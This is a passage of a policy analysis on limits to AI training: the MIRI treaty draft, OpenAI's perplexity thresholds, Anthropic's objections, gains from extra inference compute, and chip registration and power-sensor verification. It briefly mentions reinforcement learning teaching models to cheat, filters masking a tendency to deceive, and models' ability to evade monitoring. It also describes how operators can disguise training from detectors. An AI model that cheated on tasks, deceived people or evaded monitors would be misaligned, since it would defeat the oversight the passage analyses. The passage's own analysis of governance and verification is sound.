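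Pachocki also observes that progress on safety has been closely tied to progress in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the first AI assistants both useful and better behaved. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of trouble, became possible only after researchers learned to train reasoning models. A broad ban could have prevented both. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI.

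Pachocki works for a company that would lose a great deal from a research ban, but he says in his essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also wants governments to coordinate on future development.

The safety argument is the better of the two. The MIRI draft would let some sensitive research continue under monitoring, but officials would have to guess which experiments will help with alignment, and even researchers often can't tell.

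The argument about computing power has weakened as AI has taken over more of the research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If agents can find better methods by running thousands of small experiments, a limit on big runs will not slow them much. MIRI acknowledges that the same agents would make a research ban harder to enforce, because anyone with access to one could do the forbidden work. On the figures above, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with no limits on research might keep a capability that now needs 10²⁶ out of reach for one to five years. To hold it back for decades, as MIRI's plan might require, governments would have to restrict research too.

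### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will come close to the largest ones even if nobody caps anything. They compare a leading company, which multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both get better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). The small developer's effective computation therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. Starting both at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

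gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader uses more than 300,000 times as much computation, but both are close to the floor of 1.7, so the extra computation brings almost no improvement.

Under the same assumptions, adding a research ban to a cap would slow the fall in training costs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars by MIRI's estimate. If chips and algorithms both keep improving at the assumed rates, the cost of training an equally good model falls to $1,000 in about five years. If only chips keep improving, it takes about twenty years. The MIRI draft would restrict work on both chips and algorithms.

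Some of the paper's assumptions may not hold. It assumes that small developers can use algorithmic advances immediately, although leading companies keep many of their methods secret. It also assumes that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not contain. Those methods have since become central to training the most capable models.

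The biggest doubt is whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single question, but on a task of 100 steps that allows no mistakes, the first model succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. When Gundlach and colleagues extend their model to tasks with several steps, they similarly find that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

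Their data are also mixed. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best has moved closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compare models by size, a rough stand-in for the training budget, the gap seems to have stayed constant or grown, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Price affects which models people can afford to run, but the comparison by size is more relevant to a policy on training, and it does not yet support the thesis.

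Still, a fixed cap on training fails if small developers reach a dangerous level of capability, even if they remain behind the leaders. Ordinary algorithmic progress could be enough to get them there.

### Perplexity as a limit

If a FLOP buys more each year, a regulator could limit a measure that is closer to the result. OpenAI has proposed perplexity. To calculate it, a developer takes a text of T tokens that the model has not seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

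L = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))]

perplexity = e^L

The loss L in the scaling law is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options for each token. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

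*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards and argues that all developers should use it to inform shared safety standards. The test text is internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

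| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A recent model | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | None yet | New abilities that nobody can yet test for |

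The typical probability of the correct token rose surprisingly little between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, from 37% to 47%. According to 杨, Pachocki's explanation is that text has an unknown minimum level of unpredictability, and that a small fall in perplexity near this minimum can greatly increase intelligence.

This is hard to reconcile with the meek models argument that developers near the floor have little left to gain. If Pachocki is right, a small developer could trail by less than 0.1 and still have much less capable models. OpenAI's record so far supports his view, but it comes from one company whose post-training was improving at the same time.

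No one can say in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who observed that no one had predicted where on the scale each ability would appear. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, much as a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is.

It might also become relevant very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

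The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity all at once. That would explain a sudden jump without a lasting change in speed. Mowshowitz also relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it.

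### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy and suggested perplexity as its shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the policy's two principles. Under the first, laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and could loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the second, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

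The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki cited a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of the kind of progress that would justify moving on. Pachocki also wants laboratories to agree on ways to check one another's safety claims.

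Altman and Brockman's proposal would pace development in steps without taking any existing model away from anyone. It is still far from being a rule because, as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The MIRI draft specifies all three, but its system would be far more intrusive.

### Kaplan's reply

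Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important is that it leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines the results of many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

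| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Claude models | 140 |

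A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Radar Digital points out that the evaluators did not use the same settings for every model, so the scores are less exact than they appear in the table. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gap large enough that o3 would still come out ahead even with a good deal of measurement error.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test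 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. One possible reason it gives is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a line predicting a model's Epoch score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of the progress would have continued under the cap (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

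On this estimate, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, or to a world where a cap forces everyone to concentrate on post-training. The remaining progress there could well be faster than the data suggest.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes how a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as able. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be brilliant at everything else.

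The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan, quoted in The Rupture Brief, says could be "a more dangerous path". This kind of training rewards results, so a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技. The shift is plausible, since OpenAI made its big gains from reinforcement learning in the years when its pretraining scores were flat.

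A limit on loss would also be difficult to apply in practice, because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code. A limit of 0.75 would therefore mean something different at each company, and outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the values themselves. A common test set would help, but Mowshowitz notes that models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Ivanov corrected for this for open models and found that the choice of text made little difference, so a usable common scale seems achievable if the companies let someone test their models.

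These objections are serious if perplexity is the only limit, but less so if it is used alongside a compute threshold. The threshold can include reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses, and perplexity reflects better pretraining methods, which the threshold misses. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A developer can also test a model's perplexity during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit.

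Kaplan would track pretraining loss along with the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The proposal also gives independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal work, according to Radar Digital. The three added measures are closer to the danger than FLOP or perplexity. But a company can test a model's capability and its ability to evade monitoring only after building it, and MIRI chose a compute threshold because that may be too late.

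## How far a released model can improve without a new training run

A cap on FLOP or perplexity applies during training. After release, people can keep getting more out of the same model for years. They can write better instructions, connect it to other software, let it work longer, or run thousands of copies at once. The proposal to keep existing AI in use assumes that these gains are modest, so that the Deployed tier stays roughly as capable as it was when the halt began.

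### Which improvements count as training

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The frontier methods that Scher and colleagues want to control explicitly exclude prompting and anything else that leaves the parameters unchanged. Longer reasoning and teams of agents are therefore unrestricted. Adding a tool may or may not require training. A recent model can use a new database after reading a description of it in the prompt, but older models often needed fine-tuning first.

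When GPT-4 was new, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on such techniques and converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ / C

The gain from an enhancement is the computation needed to train an unenhanced model to the same score, divided by the computation used to train the enhanced model. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was at least 20.

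| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agents that divide up and review the work | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
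| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, meaning that they improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of three each year, a gain of 5 equals about a year and a half of that progress. But each figure applies to particular tests, and a technique that helps with one task may not help with another. Giving a model a calculator, for example, doesn't improve its essays. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

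The larger problem with using these figures today is that developers have since built most of the techniques into their products. A 2026 reasoning model already works through problems step by step, so prompting it to do so will not produce a ninefold gain.

The 2023 figures are still useful for judging the limit on fine-tuning. The tutoring model described earlier took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If each technique in the table used the same share of training compute on that model as in the 2023 figures, all of them would fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models. Only the InstructGPT method, at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, would need the inspectors' approval. The limit prevents a large retraining but still allows large gains on particular skills.

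### What more computation adds

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested recent models with their weights unchanged. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than benchmarks normally allow. Each model attempted every task ten times. It could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right.

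| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
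| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The small gains on the two software tests understate what a larger budget can do, because the usual budgets were already large and the experiment less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak.

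McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. A user without an answer key would often not know which answer to trust, so the gains in ordinary use are probably smaller. But they used only simple, general methods, and someone who tuned the set-up to one task could get larger gains.

The largest effects are in computer security, where AISI measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, here 80%. Raising the budget for frontier models from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that new models doubled the horizon every 4.7 months. At that rate, the sevenfold increase from letting existing models run for longer is equivalent to about 13 months of new models.

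This extra work takes little compute compared with training. By the earlier rule of thumb, running a model with 100 billion weights for 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than two millionths of the compute used to train the tutoring model. But the compute needed rises steeply with difficulty. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so ten such gains require about a thousand times the original budget.

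Whether any of this counts as improvement is arguable, since the model could have done the same work on the day of its release if someone had paid for the tokens. The distinction matters little to a regulator, because the Deployed tier is more capable than its launch scores suggest either way, and people will use more of that capability as tokens get cheaper. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a later halt would leave models in use with more capability that launch scores miss.

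### Many copies of one model

The simplest way to use many copies is to let each try alone. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% in a hundred attempts and close to 100% in a thousand. Repeated attempts only help if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Without one, users can pick the most common answer, but this will miss a correct answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are never fully independent.

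Teams of agents that talk to one another seem to add less than their reputation suggests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of such teams. In 123 comparisons the team had beaten a single quick answer from one model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the researcher compared the team with repeated independent answers. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a simple vote among five answers, with no debate and less computation, reached 74.7%. *PACE* draws on a small set of studies, but *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled test. In three model families, single agents matched or beat teams given equal amounts of reasoning on questions that require linking several facts.

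Using several agents together can improve or worsen a model's performance, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools and computation. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, and up to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the one before. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks.

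These comparisons give teams and single agents the same amount of computation, which is the right way to test whether teamwork helps. But users of a released model don't face that limit, and a team of agents can use as much computation in days as a single agent would use in decades.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is a striking example. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost in the millions of dollars. That is about a century of continuous work for one agent. The effort probably cost more than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft would normally allow, but a limit on training would not have applied to it.

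The result does not show how much the number of agents contributed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system and an unreleased model, which, according to ClawBeat, OpenAI described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just launched. To separate the effect of the agents from that of the stronger model, someone would have to run GPT-6 Astra with the same 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and run the stronger model with a single agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also notes a controversy over the result. According to ClawBeat, two mathematicians allege that their earlier research, which they had entered into OpenAI's coding tool, may have influenced the work. The problem was also unusually well suited to many agents because software can check a formal proof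 line by line, whereas few problems in medicine or politics can be checked that way.

### When limits on training stop being enough

By MIRI's reasoning, governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running or could substantially automate AI research. Scher and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs might become less important. They also cautioned that a method for using inference much more effectively could arrive with little warning.

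No public test shows that a released model can cause a global catastrophe through use alone. Models have come closer to being capable of serious crime. In an AISI exercise called The Last Ones, a model attacks a practice network in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's exercises of this kind. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at the customary 2.5 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

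The evidence on AI research comes closer to meeting MIRI's condition. Kinniment and colleagues report that the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that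 equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR also gave the models tasks that call for judgement, and they did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so these failures are evidence against the idea that models could do research alone.

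Released models can speed up the engineers who work on improving them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. The group with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the group with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The experiment was small, covered one task, and compared two models rather than AI with no AI. But it gives some idea of how much a halt between the two releases would have slowed such engineers, and how far they could have made up for it with more time.

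METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic as a whole has doubled, mostly because of AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone speeds it up about 1.7 times. They consider AI researchers superhuman roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. All of them now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR does not yet see a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

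Whether late-2026 models meet the condition therefore depends on what "substantially" means. They do not automate AI research if that means doing it without people. But MIRI's worry was that AI would find better algorithms faster than a cap could allow for, and a speed-up of 1.7 times already contributes to that. METR measured this speed-up inside a company with expert staff, vast computing power and perhaps unreleased models, so the Deployed tier alone probably has a smaller effect. Even so, a government that adopted a training limit now would be unwise to leave inference uncontrolled.

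### Options for governing use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways to govern inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The training thresholds in European law, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code do not cover inference. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. One researcher rated the mechanisms by judgement. A second person independently rated seven of them and gave five the same rating.

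One option is to make cloud companies identify their customers and keep records, as banks do. This is harder for inference than for training, because a provider handles an enormous number of small requests, many sent by other programs, rather than a few long jobs. It is also more intrusive, since the records could reveal what people asked. Other options are to verify that a company is running the model it claims to run, or to require chain-of-thought monitoring. Controls on an agent's access to tools and accounts could stop it from acting even if it tried to break a rule.

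Ansari finds that the mechanisms are ready only for cases where the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, and a small model can run on a home computer without involving a cloud company. The mechanisms therefore suit a national law on commercial services much better than a treaty between rivals.

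Limiting usage would reduce the need to read conversations. A pupil who receives fifty 1,000-token answers on each of 180 school days gets 9 million tokens in a year, less than a third of what a single attempt at The Last Ones required. A limit could therefore allow schools generous access while making large attacks difficult. Programmers would have to apply for a higher allowance, since an agent may need billions of tokens for a week's work. Someone could spread a large job over many accounts, so the limit would work only if companies knew who their customers were.

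The limit would have to apply to each customer. Aguirre's proposed cap on running speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would probably not have affected the Navier–Stokes search. Ten thousand agents that each process 100 tokens a second on a model with 100 billion weights would use 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 0.2% of that cap.

### Repairs and safety updates

A rule that froze the weights of every released model would also preserve the models' faults. Developers retrain models, for example, to resist newly discovered tricks for extracting dangerous instructions or to stop them from cheating on tasks. They can fix some faults without training, by adding a filter or changing the model's standing instructions. But a filter only hides a tendency to deceive, and developers cannot impose one on people who run downloaded weights. Any ban on retraining therefore needs an exemption for safety updates.

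The MIRI draft limits further training but leaves room for most repairs. A repair that used more than 10²³ FLOP would need an exception from the technical body, and Scher and colleagues mention safety evaluations as a possible ground for one, but not safety training. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change could allow an urgent repair, but it lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

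An unlimited exemption for safety updates would defeat the purpose of the halt, because safety training and capability training often use the same methods. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences so that it would follow instructions, which also makes a model easier to control. Davidson and colleagues credit this training with the largest gain of any technique they list. A company could therefore call almost any upgrade a safety update without lying.

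The simplest limit is a yearly allowance of computation for each model, which would also stop a company from dividing one upgrade into many small repairs. An allowance of 10²² FLOP would be enough to train the tutoring model on about 17 billion tokens, many times what an ordinary repair needs. But it would also be enough for Toolformer's kind of fine-tuning, so the regulator would need to test the model before and after each substantial update. Those tests would need large token budgets, or they could miss the gains that McFadyen and colleagues found. The exemption should also bar companies from training a released model on the outputs of a stronger one they have kept private, since Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly tenfold gain from learning from a larger model.

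A ban on any improvement would be too strict, because a model that stops cheating may complete more tasks properly. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much improvement to allow, preferably measured as an average across many tests. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks even while they improve overall, so a single score could easily overstate or understate the change. For an urgent fault, the company could install the repair first and submit the model for testing within a few weeks, provided it kept the old weights and could restore them.

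## Whether training and use can be told apart and monitored

A cap on training or a yearly allowance for updates only works if someone outside the company can check what its chips are doing. An inspector would need to know where the chips are, whether they are training a model or serving one, how large a training run is, and which methods it uses.

AI chips take up space, draw a lot of power and are expensive, so inspectors can find them mainly through records and searches. Training also leaves physical traces. An inspector who knows how many chips were training and for how long can multiply these by the chips' top speed to get an upper limit on the size of the run. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, at a top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP in five days, which is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The calculation has to cover the whole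 site because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out, an operator can present one large job as several small ones. Training methods leave hardly any physical trace, so inspectors would have to read code and question people.

### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at the factories, because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory. Monitors would track every new chip from fabrication to installation, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales records and export controls already exist, but continuous international tracking is only a proposal.

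Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite existing export controls. They calculate that even 100,000, linked together in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Their scheme therefore has to include finding old chips as well as tracking new ones.

Under the draft, each government would register its clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it every 90 days. Large sites are hard to leave out because 10,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about that size. They also propose inspecting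 places such as aluminium smelters, where heavy power use could hide a data centre. Sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, so finding a cluster that small depends on sales records, informers and black-market investigations.

The draft's timetable begins with the largest clusters. The running times below are those of Scher and colleagues.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters above this size |
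|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about when a cluster of exactly the threshold size could finish a run at the limit. But a cluster slightly below a threshold gets the next, much later deadline. A cluster with 9,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 31 hours, more than a week before its registration was due. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty, which gives governments 120 days to find and gather all covered clusters.

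Gathering the chips need not disrupt users much. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips could generally stay where they are and install monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared, monitored sites, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do with rented chips. A university with 50 H100s, for example, would no longer house them in its own machine room but would still have their computing power. The compulsory move is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues note that the US government would have to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

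Inspectors would be present continuously at the registered sites. They could demand entry to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long done comparable work. However, a surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could veto a search of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the members of the team. A state could therefore keep inspectors out, though blocking a search would arouse suspicion.

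### The 16-chip limit

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice perhaps half that, because chips spend time waiting for data. The whole cluster therefore performs

16 × ½ × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, and 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks. Scher and colleagues get half those times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. The shorter times are the better guide for a regulator because the draft counts each low-precision operation in full.

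An owner could pass the approval threshold in a week or two without anyone noticing, but would need years to reach the size the draft bans. A school could run a modest model on its own machines without registering anything. Training spread over many sites is harder to detect, so the draft would also restrict research on it.

When MIRI discussed the draft on an online forum, one commenter called the 16-H100 limit too low. The commenter wrote that the largest training runs now take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have caused no catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years for such a run. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, the commenter argued, a cluster of about 64 would still need 50 years, so 64 should be safe. MIRI's side replied that the draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the size the commenter used, and that this largely explains the different conclusions.

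The disagreement is therefore about how much training is safe. If the 10²⁴ limit is right, 64 chips are too many, because they could reach it in a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers. If today's largest runs are a safe benchmark, the commenter has a good case for now, but algorithmic progress at its historical rate of about threefold a year would use up a tenfold margin in just over two years. A looser chip limit would therefore depend even more on effective restrictions on research.

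### Sensors that recognise training

Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second. Several tests in 2026 looked for this pattern in the chips' power use.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. They also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of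 the time. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A detector that learns from examples of forbidden work may miss training that an operator disguises in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that avoids this problem by using recordings of only permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. On one H200 GPU, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

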